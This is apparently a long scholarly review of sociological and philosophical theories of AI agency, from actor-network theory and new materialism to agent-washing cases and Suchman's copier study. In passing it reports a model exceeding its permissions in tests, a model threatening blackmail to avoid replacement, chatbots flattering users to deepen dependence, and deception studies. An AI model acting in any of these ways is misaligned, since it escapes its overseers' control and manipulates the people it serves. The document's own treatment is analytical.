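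Anicker and colleagues distinguish agents from nonagents by the abilities that others attribute to an entity and by its relative power in social networks. SCOT could adopt this account of agency most easily, because "agent" becomes one more meaning that relevant social groups give to an artifact, and they can disagree about it as they disagreed about the air tyre. Researchers can also test part of this account. DIID's *Large Language Models as communicative actors* describes a project that Anicker initiated, funded until March 2028, with experiments on whether a chatbot has different effects on people who regard it as an agent.

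### How scientists divide judgment with machines

In *Reassembling Agency* (2025), Lee studies people deciding how much discretion to give machines. Lee has observed and interviewed life scientists on and off since 2011, and coined the verb "agencing" for how they arrange and argue about who or what in the laboratory gets to make a judgment. This is difficult partly because a laboratory that imports an algorithm or a trained model also imports choices that other people made when they built it.

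Lee describes three ideal types, simplified patterns that real laboratories mix. In the "concentrated" type, scientists study a few specimens closely. One group spends weeks photographing and scanning a handful of animals to learn how they regrow amputated limbs. Its members trust human judgment and worry about losing touch with the specimen or letting an algorithm clean the data too much. In the "panoramic" type, scientists have far too many samples to know individually, so they leave the cleaning and comparison to algorithms and worry about noise and bias.

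The "emergent" type covers machine learning. Scientists prepare data, let a program find a pattern that predicts well, and check the result against a trusted set of measurements. A computer scientist told Lee about an image-recognition model built to detect depression in mothers' faces. The model also grouped the data by the actors' faces, which nobody had programmed it to do. The scientist also said, admitting to some exaggeration, that about 85% of the work in machine learning is on data.

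Lee concludes that AI redistributes judgment in science but does not break with the past. Epidemiologists and quantitative sociologists have long analyzed data that others collected, and Lee traces this division between collecting and analyzing data to the statistics of the 1700s and 1800s. Lee also warns against treating AI as business as usual, since a laboratory that tinkers with models works differently from one that tinkers with specimens.

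The continuity is convincing for the machines in these laboratories, which classify and predict while a scientist decides what to do with the answer. None of Lee's three types covers a machine that chooses the next experiment, runs it and revises the plan, so the conclusion doesn't extend to agents without new fieldwork. The concept of agencing still applies to agents. For example, a research group that lets an agent run experiments overnight but not order chemicals has divided judgment between people and a machine, and Lee's method would be a good way to find out why the group chose that division.

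### Conditions that a bacterium meets

Barandiaran, a philosopher, and Almendros, who works in science and technology studies, do not accept that convention can settle what a language model is. Their paper *Transforming Agency* (2024) starts from what many definitions of an agent share, "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and draws three conditions from it.

On one account, a system must meet three conditions to be an agent. The first is individuality, which requires the system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so mark itself off from its surroundings. The second is normativity, which requires its goals or norms to come from its own need to keep going. The third is interactional asymmetry, which requires the system to be the source of what it does. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three. Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane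 around them. Because it has to keep making them, some chemicals are good for it and others are bad, whether or not anyone judges them so. It also moves itself toward the good ones. A hospital patient being looked after by a nurse doesn't meet the third condition in that interaction, because the care serves the patient's own norms but the patient isn't the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models do not meet the first two conditions, because people and their equipment keep a model in existence and the measure of error that shapes it in training comes from outside. They think models partly meet the third. A bare model only responds to prompts, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes. When developers add memory, tools and planning, the model's output becomes its next input and it can steer itself to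 some extent. They call the result an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. Its output resembles purposeful behavior because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from, but in Barandiaran and Almendros's view the purposes are not its own.

They argue that a chatbot has no norms of its own partly because it doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone asks. That evidence is out of date, since a coding agent now catches many of its own errors without anyone asking. They can answer that a person still supplied the standard of success, and by their definition they are right. But under that definition normativity has very little to do with ability, because an agent could outperform every programmer in a company and still fail a condition that a bacterium meets.

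Whether language models count as agents also depends on one's philosophy of mind. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that if having a mind means processing information, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. They reject that view in favor of embodied theories, which tie the mind to a living body and its needs. Knowing that an agent isn't alive does little to help predict whether it will delete customer records. Still, unlike a pure status theory, their account lets us identify what would change the verdict. An agent that rented its own servers, and stopped running if it failed to earn the rent, would come closer to meeting the first two conditions.

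### Machines that act without a license

A theory that treats agency as only a status has trouble explaining why some machines merit that status and others don't. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that responded to keywords in what people typed. As Schrape recounts, Weizenbaum wanted to show that real dialogue with a machine was impossible, and was disturbed when some users attributed emotions to it. Nothing in the program justified the standing they gave it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) raises a similar worry about government. If a machine's moral standing depends on how people perceive it, whoever designs the interface can influence that standing. The paper uses the term "ethics sink" for cases where people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent and so fail to notice that no person is answering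 for what it did.

It is also unclear how the theory applies to a machine that acts effectively when nobody has licensed it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's tests. If agency is a license, it seems that no agent did this. But if such a model alters a database, the database has changed whether or not anyone regards the model as an agent.

The best reply draws on how licenses work. A driving license is also a status that no examination of a driver's body would reveal, but examiners grant it after a test of ability, and they can make mistakes. An unlicensed driver can still drive, but the missing license affects what happens afterwards, such as who pays for any damage. Anicker and colleagues can accommodate this because attributed abilities are one of their two criteria. ELIZA's users attributed to the program an ability it lacked, and a better test would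 have corrected them. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ability that its license did not cover.

The reply works only if there is something to test. Examiners need a description of driving that doesn't mention licenses, and a status theory of agency likewise needs a description of what machines can do that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's lower two levels provide one. The two theories are more useful together than alone because a researcher can then look for mismatches, such as a capable machine that nobody has licensed or an incapable one that everybody trusts. But a sociologist who combines them has given up the claim that agency is only a status.

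The second criterion, relative power, raises a problem that is easy to miss in the driving analogy. Withdrawing a license has an effect only if somebody can enforce the decision. California could take autonomous vehicles off its roads because they are large and visible, and they need the roads to operate. An agent built on a model with downloadable weights can run on any computer that is powerful enough, so a state that revoked its license would have to find everyone with a copy.

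## New materialist theories of agency spread across people and things

Treating agency as a license to act, or as a place on a scale, assigns it to a particular holder. New materialists, who treat matter itself as active, instead see agency as spread across human and nonhuman bodies. The political theorist Bennett, in *Vibrant Matter* (2010), and the physicist and feminist theorist Barad (2003) wrote two of the best-known versions of this view. They disagree about whether a thing has any powers of its own before it meets other things, a question that also applies to language models.

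### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, and more than a hundred power plants shut down. As Bennett tells it, several generators in Ohio and Michigan dropped out for unrelated reasons, which changed how current flowed through the transmission lines. A brush fire burned one line, and others touched trees. Each failure put more load on the remaining lines, and plants disconnected automatically to protect their equipment. Within one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie went offline.

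Bennett pays particular attention to a shortage of reactive power. Current and voltage in the grid rise and fall in waves. When the waves are in step, they deliver active power, which runs lamps and hair dryers. When they are out of step, they deliver reactive power, which does no useful work itself but maintains the voltage that the whole system needs. Reactive power also fades over distance. After a 1992 law separated the production of electricity from its distribution, utilities bought more power from distant plants, and the heavily loaded lines used up more reactive power. The plants could have produced more of it, but that would have left them with less electricity to sell, so a shortage developed that nobody had planned.

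Bennett calls the grid an "assemblage", a term from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. It means an ad hoc grouping of diverse elements that no member controls and that can do what no member could alone. Electrons, trees, the fire, energy traders and members of Congress all belong to it, and all of them act. When the lines south of Lake Erie failed, the power they had been carrying reversed and ran counterclockwise around the lake, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario into Michigan. Bennett writes that electricity sometimes chooses its path "on the spot".

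This is a good account of the accident, but little of it depends on the theory. Bennett takes the main causes from the official US-Canadian task force, whose investigators found them without treating matter as alive. An engineer with complete data on the grid could also have calculated the current's new route around the lake, because current divides among the available lines according to how strongly each one impedes it.

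### Things that do not exist before their relations

Barad starts from a physics experiment in which light passes through two narrow slits and produces a pattern of bands, as waves do. If the experimenter modifies the apparatus to detect which slit each photon goes through, the pattern disappears. Barad reads the physicist Niels Bohr as saying that each apparatus gives a definite meaning to one of the words "wave" and "particle", and that neither word names a property the light already had. On this reading, the experimenter observes the light and the apparatus together.

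Barad extends this to everything. In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad explains that "interaction" implies that things exist separately before they act on one another. "Intra-action" means instead that things get their boundaries and properties from their relation. An "agential cut" is the practical arrangement that separates the observed from the observer in a given case. On this view, agency is "an enactment, not something that someone or something has".

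Bennett's and Barad's theories both go further than ANT, but in opposite directions. A researcher can follow Callon's symmetry as a rule for writing about people and things in the same terms, whereas Bennett claims that matter has a vitality, or "thing-power", however anyone describes it. Barad claims that actors become separate only through their relations, so there are no separate actors for a network to connect beforehand. In Latour's example, a gunman and a gun change each other when they meet, but under Barad's theory they would not be separate things before they met.

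Barad's idea is useful for deciding where an AI agent begins and ends. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the model, the harness, the tools and the user's instructions all contribute. An evaluator who reports that the model deleted the records has drawn a boundary that someone else could draw differently.

Bohr's physics carries over less well to language models, although Barad denies that extending his ideas beyond the laboratory is only an analogy. In Bohr's physics, a measurement that nobody makes has no settled result. A language model's output is determined by its weights, its input and the random numbers used to pick each word, so the result of a test that nobody runs is already settled. An evaluator can also run two different tests on identical copies and attribute both results to the same weights.

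### Materials and habits of description

*The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (Puzio, 2025) draws on both ANT and new materialism. Puzio thinks the debate about whether language models have agency has focused too much on the properties of individuals and too little on materials. Puzio's framework covers the material conditions under which a model is produced, the form it takes in people's devices, and its effects on people and their bodies. It includes workers, technology companies and the environment, which chatbot users rarely see. This corrects the impression that a model is only text, but it doesn't settle whether the model is an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros also stress the material side of language models, and conclude that they are not autonomous agents.

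*The Return of the Nonhuman* (2026) identifies five habits in social theorists' writing that keep humans at the center, even in work meant to include nonhumans.

- Theorists separate nature from society before the analysis begins.
- They treat entities as finished units. Reports on a famous mountain lion in Los Angeles present a single animal, and leave in the background the GPS signals, camera traps and genetic samples that researchers used to identify it.
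- They take human abilities such as planning for granted but demand proof of them in crows.
- They promise symmetry and then withdraw it, so that a system "participates" until its output goes astray and then becomes an object to evaluate.
- They write that software "assists" and a person "decides", however much the software narrowed the choice.

The article opens with a surgeon who removed a gallbladder using an AI-guided camera and afterwards said, "I did it alone with the robot". The article treats this remark as a human-centered rearrangement of what happened. But the surgeon also said that the camera followed the surgeon's hands. If so, the human-centered description is accurate. The criticism has more force when software makes the plan. A programmer who says that a coding agent "assisted" with a repair that it planned, wrote and tested is understating what the agent did. Telling these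 cases apart requires finding out who or what chose the steps, but the article recommends hesitating before assigning agency at all.

It also criticizes Bennett, arguing that phrases such as "thing-power" treat agency as a property things have before they enter any relation, an idea ANT had set out to deny. The weights of a language model support Bennett here, since they keep their tendencies wherever someone runs them.

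### Chatbots that seek power

Writers on AI risk use "power-seeking" to describe the possibility that a future system will try to gain resources and control to help it reach its goals. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (*Thesis Eleven*, 2026) applies the term to ordinary chatbots. It adds "seek power" to Latour's list of verbs for what things can do, such as allow, encourage and block. Power here means only the ability to act or to affect something strongly, or control over others. A nonhuman actor seeks power if it tends, alone or together with other actors, to extend what it does now in ways that would give it more power later.

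The article is meant to fill two gaps in ANT. Latour wanted researchers to attribute an action to something only if the action left an observable trace, but a future gain in power has not left one. Critics have also accused ANT and new materialism of neglecting inequality and capitalism. For example, Rekret (2018) argues in *The Head, The Hand, and Matter* that new materialist claims about agency distract from capitalist control over people's labor. The concept of power-seeking directs researchers to the promises and forecasts that attract money and resources now, for the sake of a future that may never arrive. It applies to much more than AI. The article's other examples include warships and missiles, as countries with large arsenals push others to catch up, and regulations that expand to deal with conduct regulators only suspect.

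The article's argument about chatbots starts from a 2025 claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Every chatbot is therefore inferior to a planned successor that needs far more computing power, data, land and water. The article predicts that much of the data will come from people, because models trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate.

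A chatbot's development therefore depends on keeping people in conversation. Chatbots imitate human talk, sound authoritative, flatter their users and remember what those users said. The conversations provide new data and encourage people to depend on the chatbot, which leads to more conversations. The article cites American research in which users rated flattering chatbots as more moral and trustworthy than less flattering ones. Users were also less likely to apologize for abusive behavior after talking to the flattering ones.

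This is the best use of new materialism in the debate about AI, because it describes how a machine's influence can grow without any machine planning it. A regulator who watched only for scheming machines would overlook a chatbot that gained influence by being pleasant. The concept also suggests practical questions, such as what a chatbot does now, whether its influence is growing, which arrangements help that influence grow and who loses as a result. But the article uses the chatbot as an illustration and does not measure any of this. A researcher could measure it by comparing versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much they flatter users.

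The article is much less convincing about AI risk, which it compares to stories about gods and demons. It argues that models reproduce statistical patterns in human writing, so one of Anthropic's models had no motive when it threatened blackmail in a simulated test. It supports this by claiming that the available evidence suggests language models are poorly suited to solving open mathematical problems without human help.

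That premise lasted four months. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each with three parts, can all be true together. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*, but in Anthropic's algorithm the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

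The article also points out that current models are not expected to overcome the theoretical limits of computation, which is still true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, for example, and polynomial time is the usual standard for a feasible computation. But the same limits apply to every other computer, and a machine would not have to exceed them to outwit a company or a government.

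Most of the article's analysis of chatbots still holds, because it never depended on models being bad at mathematics. A chatbot that can prove theorems can also flatter people and collect their conversations. But developers need those conversations less than the article assumes, since they can now improve models without new ones, through training in which software grades the output. Companies still want users for the revenue.

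The article's contrast between everyday chatbots and imaginary schemers also conflicts with its definition of power-seeking. It dismisses the blackmail because the model had no motive, but the definition doesn't require one. If a warship can seek power, so can a model that acts to avoid replacement. The article could require a motive and stop counting warships as power-seeking, or drop the requirement and count the blackmail too.

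### Blame, and the difference between a planner and a power line

The oldest objection to distributed agency is that it excuses people from responsibility. FirstEnergy, an Ohio company whose power plant was involved early in the blackout, had reason to welcome the theory. Its spokesman asked investigators to consider power flowing along unintended routes, and Bennett notes that its directors were "all too eager" to conclude that nobody was to blame. Yet Bennett also says individuals are incapable of bearing full responsibility for their effects, and she declines to call deregulation and corporate greed the real culprits.

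Cubitt (2010) objected that Bennett had left out the interaction between the public utility and the market, and that the investigation had identified FirstEnergy as central. The first objection is overstated, since Bennett explains how the market made reactive power scarce. The second is harder to answer, because a regulator deciding whom to fine has to rank the causes in some way.

Critics have raised similar doubts about new materialism in climate politics. In *New materialism and the politics of climate action* (Muldoon, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2025), Hatzisavvidou worries that the approach could shift responsibility onto an uncontrollable environment just when people most need to act. Apostolidis calls the assemblage a "catch-all notion" and asks why anyone must credit ice and plants with power to see that Greenland's melting ice sheet has complicated effects. In *Artifacts have consequences,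 not agency*, Hornborg (2017) argues that exposing exploitation requires the distinctions between subject and object that these theories dissolve.

Bennett replies that a distributed view gives investigators more places to look for the sources of harm, including infrastructure and energy policy as well as selfish intentions. She still holds people answerable for which assemblages they join or leave. She compares a person in an assemblage to someone riding a bicycle on gravel, who can steer by leaning but does not fully control the bicycle. Barad argues that possibilities for acting exist at every moment and bring a responsibility to intervene. Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) challenge the objection itself in *Vectoral Agents*, arguing that assigning outcomes to individuals is a technique of power, which courts and employers continue to use even as algorithms take over more of the work.

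These replies guard well against scapegoating, for example when a company blames one employee for approving an agent's bad change. They help less in deciding who should pay for the damage, and a company that sells agents would benefit from a long list of contributors. Bennett also needs further argument to get from shared causes to weaker responsibility, because courts routinely divide damages among several parties and still hold each responsible.

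The other standing objection is that a theory in which everything acts cannot distinguish a planner from a power line. Bennett accepts that different materials have different powers, and that people can form intentions and reflect on them. But she asks how anyone can be sure that nonhuman processes differ in kind from human agency, since nobody knows how human agency works. However, people can compare how two things behave without knowing how either works.

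The blackout is a hard case for that comparison, because electricity did go around a blocked route, much as an agent tries another command when one fails. But a user can give the agent a new goal, which nobody can do with an electric current. If a user tells a coding agent to archive old customer records instead of deleting them, and leaves the files and tools unchanged, the agent takes whatever steps seem likely to achieve the new goal. An engineer who wants to redirect a current has to change the lines, the generators or the demand, and can calculate the result without mentioning aims.

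Hornborg's alternative wouldn't capture this difference either, because Hornborg wants to refine the distinction between sentient and non-sentient things. An AI agent may plan without being sentient, in which case Hornborg's distinction would group it with the cables. New materialists could add planning to their vocabulary, as Campedelli did, but nothing in Bennett's or Barad's theory gives them a reason to look for it.

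## What document studies find about the word "agentic"

New materialists spread agency across everything that takes part in an event, but most people who build and sell AI agents locate it in the machine. Timaite and Castelle wanted to know what AI researchers mean when they write this way, so they read research papers from the mid-1990s to the present. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent" and looked up how the most cited papers defined an agent. They then traced each definition back to its sources and forward to papers that cited it, and chose a few definitions they considered exemplary.

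They compared these definitions using a grid based on work in linguistic anthropology. Half of the grid covers flexibility, meaning whether an agent controls its behavior, designs it to achieve something, and anticipates how others will react. The other half covers accountability, meaning whether others praise or blame the agent, and whether it has rights and duties to act and to give reasons.

Five of the grid's six definitions from 1993 to 1997 get identical scores. They treat agency as belonging to an individual, include control and design, and leave out anticipation and all three kinds of accountability. The sixth is by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied systems of several interacting programs. He thought autonomy was a social notion, and expected an agent that had benefited from another's actions to return the favor.

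The same researchers also disagreed about "autonomy". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, call a system autonomous if it can use experience to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, whoever set the goal. The roboticist Tim Smithers required the behavior to originate in the system itself and to keep evolving, so that an observer could not predict it. A coding agent working on a user's request meets Russell and Norvig's condition but probably not Smithers's. More recently, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy is the only component of agency that its scenarios vary.

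Six hand-picked definitions can't show how common a usage was, though some come from the field's best-known texts. Timaite and Castelle also conclude that the concept of agency in these texts is incoherent, which goes beyond what the grid shows. That conclusion follows only if accountability is part of what "agency" means, a premise they took from anthropology and sociology. An engineer could reply that the 1990s definitions described a kind of program and left out liability because it is a matter for lawyers, just as a definition of an engine leaves out who pays for a crash.

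### More agency, or less human control

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is not a quantity, so a model cannot have more of it than its predecessor. They object to phrases such as "increasingly agentic", and to "agenticness", a term OpenAI used in a 2023 white paper. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) responds to the same confusion about terminology, but it adopts "agenticness" for the degree to which a system shows several characteristics, including goal-directed behavior, learning and coherence over time.

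*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on five levels by how much control people give up. The levels could apply to an online shop as follows.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Drafts a reply for a clerk |
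| Router | Which prepared path to follow | How each path works | Sends a complaint to refunds or deliveries |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool and its inputs | What the program does | Looks up an order |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Handles a refund from complaint to payment |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing | Repairs the payment code |

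The top level is hard to apply because they define it in two ways. Under their table, any agent that writes and runs code qualifies, including many that companies now sell. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a test copy of the shop. They want nobody to build fully autonomous agents, so under the first definition they would oppose a large part of the current software industry, and under the second only agents that nobody has confined.

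Mitchell and colleagues also argue that risks to people rise with each level. They gathered statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and research, and worked out how more autonomy would affect values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They did not count incidents at each level, so the rise in risk is inferred. Much of their reasoning is plausible. For example, an agent that can write new code can create a security hole that its developers didn't foresee.

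They avoid the word "agency" because philosophers usually tie it to mental states, which AI systems are not known to have. Timaite and Castelle accept that this makes autonomy partly a relation between people and software, but object that "full autonomy" again treats it as something a machine can have alone. Their objection is fair for the top level of the scale, because even an agent that writes its own code runs on a computer that somebody can switch off. It is weaker for the lower levels, because an owner who replaces a router with a multi-step agent hands over particular decisions that anyone who reads the program can list.

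A model's level depends on the program around it, as it does on Rammert's scale, so the five levels don't measure the model's own agency. Timaite and Castelle's argument therefore counts against the claim that one model has more agency than another, but not against the claim that one arrangement leaves more decisions to software than another.

### Where the blame goes

Timaite and Castelle's other main conclusion is that calling models agents can move blame away from companies, which they call "agency washing". People who accept that a model acted may blame a neural network that nobody can understand instead of the firm that sold it. In the extreme case, a legislature would make AI agents legal persons, and companies could avoid liability for what their products did, even though an agent with no money could not compensate anyone. They think lawmakers are unlikely to do this soon.

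The papers Timaite and Castelle read show that companies have a motive for shifting blame, but not that the word "agent" shifts it. In one of their own examples, Kenton and colleagues (2021) called language models "agents" but attributed possible deception to designers who had specified the wrong objective. Timaite and Castelle acknowledge that this keeps people accountable. Regulators can also use the industry's word and still hold companies responsible. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the guidance makes businesses that use AI agents responsible for what the agents do, even if someone else designed or supplied them.

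### How papers on AI catastrophe describe AI

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). They searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

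They call the papers' worldview technological determinist because the papers typically treat AI as a stand-alone "autonomous" agent whose abilities keep growing. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, data centers or political conditions that AI development depends on. One exception, by Leggett, compares uncontrollable AI to a market economy that already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital. Another, by Thorstad, argues that physical limits and diminishing returns to research will slow progress.

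The review is good evidence of a blind spot in journal articles, although it mostly gives frequencies in phrases such as "many papers". It is weaker evidence about the wider debate because, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, much writing on AI risk appears in blogs and books, and critics of the idea seem to publish outside these two databases. Their method also cannot establish their conclusion that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios. A forecast that ignores chip supply may well get the date wrong, but the system it describes could still be dangerous. Thorstad's slowdown also hasn't arrived, since METR found AI time horizons growing faster in 2026 than before.

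Other critics think the language of safety research affects its results. Timaite and Castelle discuss a study in which the researcher told models that they wanted to achieve something that required deception, and then reported deceptive behavior. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) makes a similar argument about "agentic misalignment", Anthropic's name for the behavior in its blackmail tests. Costa points out that "agentic" refers only to a model running in a harness, and argues that researchers who use the name assume the agency they later "discover" in their results.

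This criticism is stronger for the words in a prompt than for those in a report. If Anthropic had called the same tests "tool-use misalignment" in its report, the models would have produced the same threats. But removing a goal from the prompt may change what the model does. A close reader can identify the suspect sentence, and an experimenter can then run the test with and without it.

### Relabeled products and hidden workers

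People who dismiss "agentic" as marketing may mean that companies overuse the label, that they overstate how much their products do unaided, or that autonomy isn't a property of machines. Texts alone can establish overuse, because overuse is about how people use a word. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) asks whether "agentic AI" is a new name for the intelligent agents and multi-agent systems that researchers have studied for decades. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes the industry's usage as "watered down", since it often means just a program that calls a language model several times. Mitchell and colleagues found companies applying "agent" even to systems that answer a single prompt and stop.

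*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports that "agentic AI" still had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025. None of these works counts how many products carry the label without deserving it, but the CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) gives a rough indication. It found that most consumer AI had so far worked as a tool, leaving the user to coordinate and act.

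To show that a company overstated its product's autonomy, someone has to compare the advertising with what the product did. Regulators can often do this because they can obtain internal records. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply in September 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, finds that scrutiny has since intensified. Lawyers now also use the term "agent washing" for inflated claims about autonomy. Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Agent Washing*, warn companies that such claims are easier to test than most claims about AI.

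The clearest case concerns Presto, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-thru restaurants and told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that it did not. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. Presto advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but that rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

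Prosecutors describe something similar at Nate, a shopping app whose founder raised more than $40 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the founder claimed that AI completed purchases autonomously, but hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero. These are 2025 allegations, not court findings.

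A third case involved a product that didn't work. Air AI sold software agents that it said could replace sales staff and needed "zero management". The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that buyers had to write an answer in advance for every possible question. One customer spent months building a test agent for a construction company, and it hung up on people, read its private instructions aloud and made up answers. The FTC later proposed an order banning Air AI from marketing business opportunities (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities*).

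These cases show that some companies sold human labor or faulty software as machine autonomy, but not how common this is, because regulators look for wrongdoing and don't sample the market. The products also went on sale before the current generation of agents. Hidden workers could type in hamburger orders while customers waited, but hidden labor can't explain an agent that quickly completes programming tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Timaite and Castelle predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", partly because it would seem absurd to blame an agent or exchange gifts with it. It may still seem absurd, but agents still became much better at long tasks. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), Salvaggio, a critic of the industry, advises other critics to stop relying on the argument that the technology doesn't work. Salvaggio points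 out that if it didn't work, it wouldn't threaten anyone's job.

Texts alone cannot show that autonomy isn't a property of machines. A definition that leaves out accountability reflects its author's interests rather than what a machine lacks. Presto's records are more useful, and they partly support the relational view. Its system was more than 95% autonomous if one counted only the restaurant's staff and not autonomous at all if one counted everybody, so the figure depended on which people were counted as part of the system. But it also depended on the machine. In June 2023 Presto began testing a version that differed mainly in its software, which could complete some orders itself, and workers then had to enter about 70% of orders instead of all of them.

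## What fieldwork shows about machines said to act on their own

A regulator's investigation revealed Presto's hidden order takers. Ethnographers look for this kind of hidden work by spending time with the people who do it. They were studying supposedly intelligent machines long before companies sold AI agents, and their best-known study is about a photocopier.

### The copier that gave instructions

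*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) is a study of a large photocopier with a computer attached. Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and the study became a book in 1987. The computer ran an "expert help system" designed to guide first-time users. Users answered on-screen questions about the job they wanted. The program then chose a plan for that job and displayed it as instructions, a few at a time, on the assumption that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan. Sensors registered when someone closed a cover or pressed a button and triggered the next display.

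Suchman videotaped first-time users, some in pairs. Pairs were useful because two people doing a simple job together keep telling each other what they think is going on. She arranged her transcripts in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, which of their actions it could detect, what it displayed, and why the designers had made it respond that way.

One pair wanted double-sided copies of a bound journal. They first had to make a loose master copy by copying each page on the glass. To reach the glass, they raised a part called the Bound Document Aid, which works like a large lid and has a smaller sliding cover inside. When the display showed an instruction to slide "the document cover" to the left, one of them asked whether that meant the large lid, and the other shut it. The table summarizes what happened next.

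| What the users did, undetected | What the machine detected | What it displayed | The designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistook the large lid for the document cover | Lid shut | How to raise the lid | Copying a bound document requires a raised lid |
| Took this for the next step, then reread it and decided to "do it again" | Lid raised | How to place the document and close the cover | The cover is the next thing to close |
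| Searched inside and found the real cover | Cover closed | An instruction to press Start | The copier is ready to print |

The pair did not realize at first that they had gone back a step. One of them admitted that she hadn't slid anything ("I just banged it down"), but a new display seemed to confirm that their last action was correct. The help system detected only that the lid had closed, whereas a human expert beside them would have heard the question about the lid and pointed to the cover.

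After each action it detected, the help system chose its next instruction by working backward from the last step of the job until it found a condition the user had not yet met. When the same pair repeated a job with the journal already on the glass, the system correctly skipped the instructions for putting it there. But the same rule produced the loop, because shutting the lid undid a condition they had already met.

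Other users had trouble that the sensors could not detect. Two people who wanted five copies got one because they were still making the master. They tried to fix a job that was going well. Another pair put only the first page of a longer document into the automatic feeder. The copier made four copies of that page, as requested, and its sensors detected no problem.

Suchman concluded that designs like this one confuse plans with actions. A plan made in advance must be vague, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, and an account given afterwards leaves out the improvising that made the plan work. While acting, people use a plan as one resource among several, along with the objects in front of them and whatever has just happened. Suchman calls this "situated action". One pair, for example, understood an instruction about a latch only after they had pushed the latch and the lid started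 to open. Svein (2023), in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, quotes a comparison from the 1987 book, in which a plan no more controls someone's actions than a map controls a traveler's movements.

The tapes are strong evidence that people have to work out what instructions mean, but weaker evidence about people who already know a job. Suchman chose beginners, however, because their troubles reveal work that practiced users do without anyone noticing. The conclusion also applies only to the people, because for the copier, she writes, the plan "directly determines the system's behavior".

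### Autonomy as an effect of arrangements

Suchman later turned from how people understand machines to whether machines act by themselves. Artz explains in *From Digital Turn to Agentic Turn* (2026) that a 1998 paper by Suchman treats a machine's agency as something people attribute to it within a particular arrangement of people and equipment. The machine looks independent partly because the work of coordinating, interpreting and repairing is out of sight. In 2016 Suchman and Jutta Weber applied this approach to autonomous weapons, treating autonomy as an effect of such arrangements rather than a property of the weapon. Someone who takes this view would investigate whether a drone selects its own targets by asking who defined a target, who supplied the data and who can call off an attack.

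However, a machine can rely on hidden people and still do much of the work, depending on what those people do. Presto's workers entered the orders themselves, whereas the technicians who maintain a coding agent's servers don't write the code the agent produces.

In 2023 Suchman also argued against treating "AI" as a single thing, a habit that critics of the industry share with its promoters. This is good advice for fieldworkers, because an agent that analyzes fruit flies and one that repairs an online shop may have little in common apart from the label. But they may run on the same model. A fault the model learned in training could then appear in both workplaces, and a researcher who studied each one separately might mistake it for a local problem.

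### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

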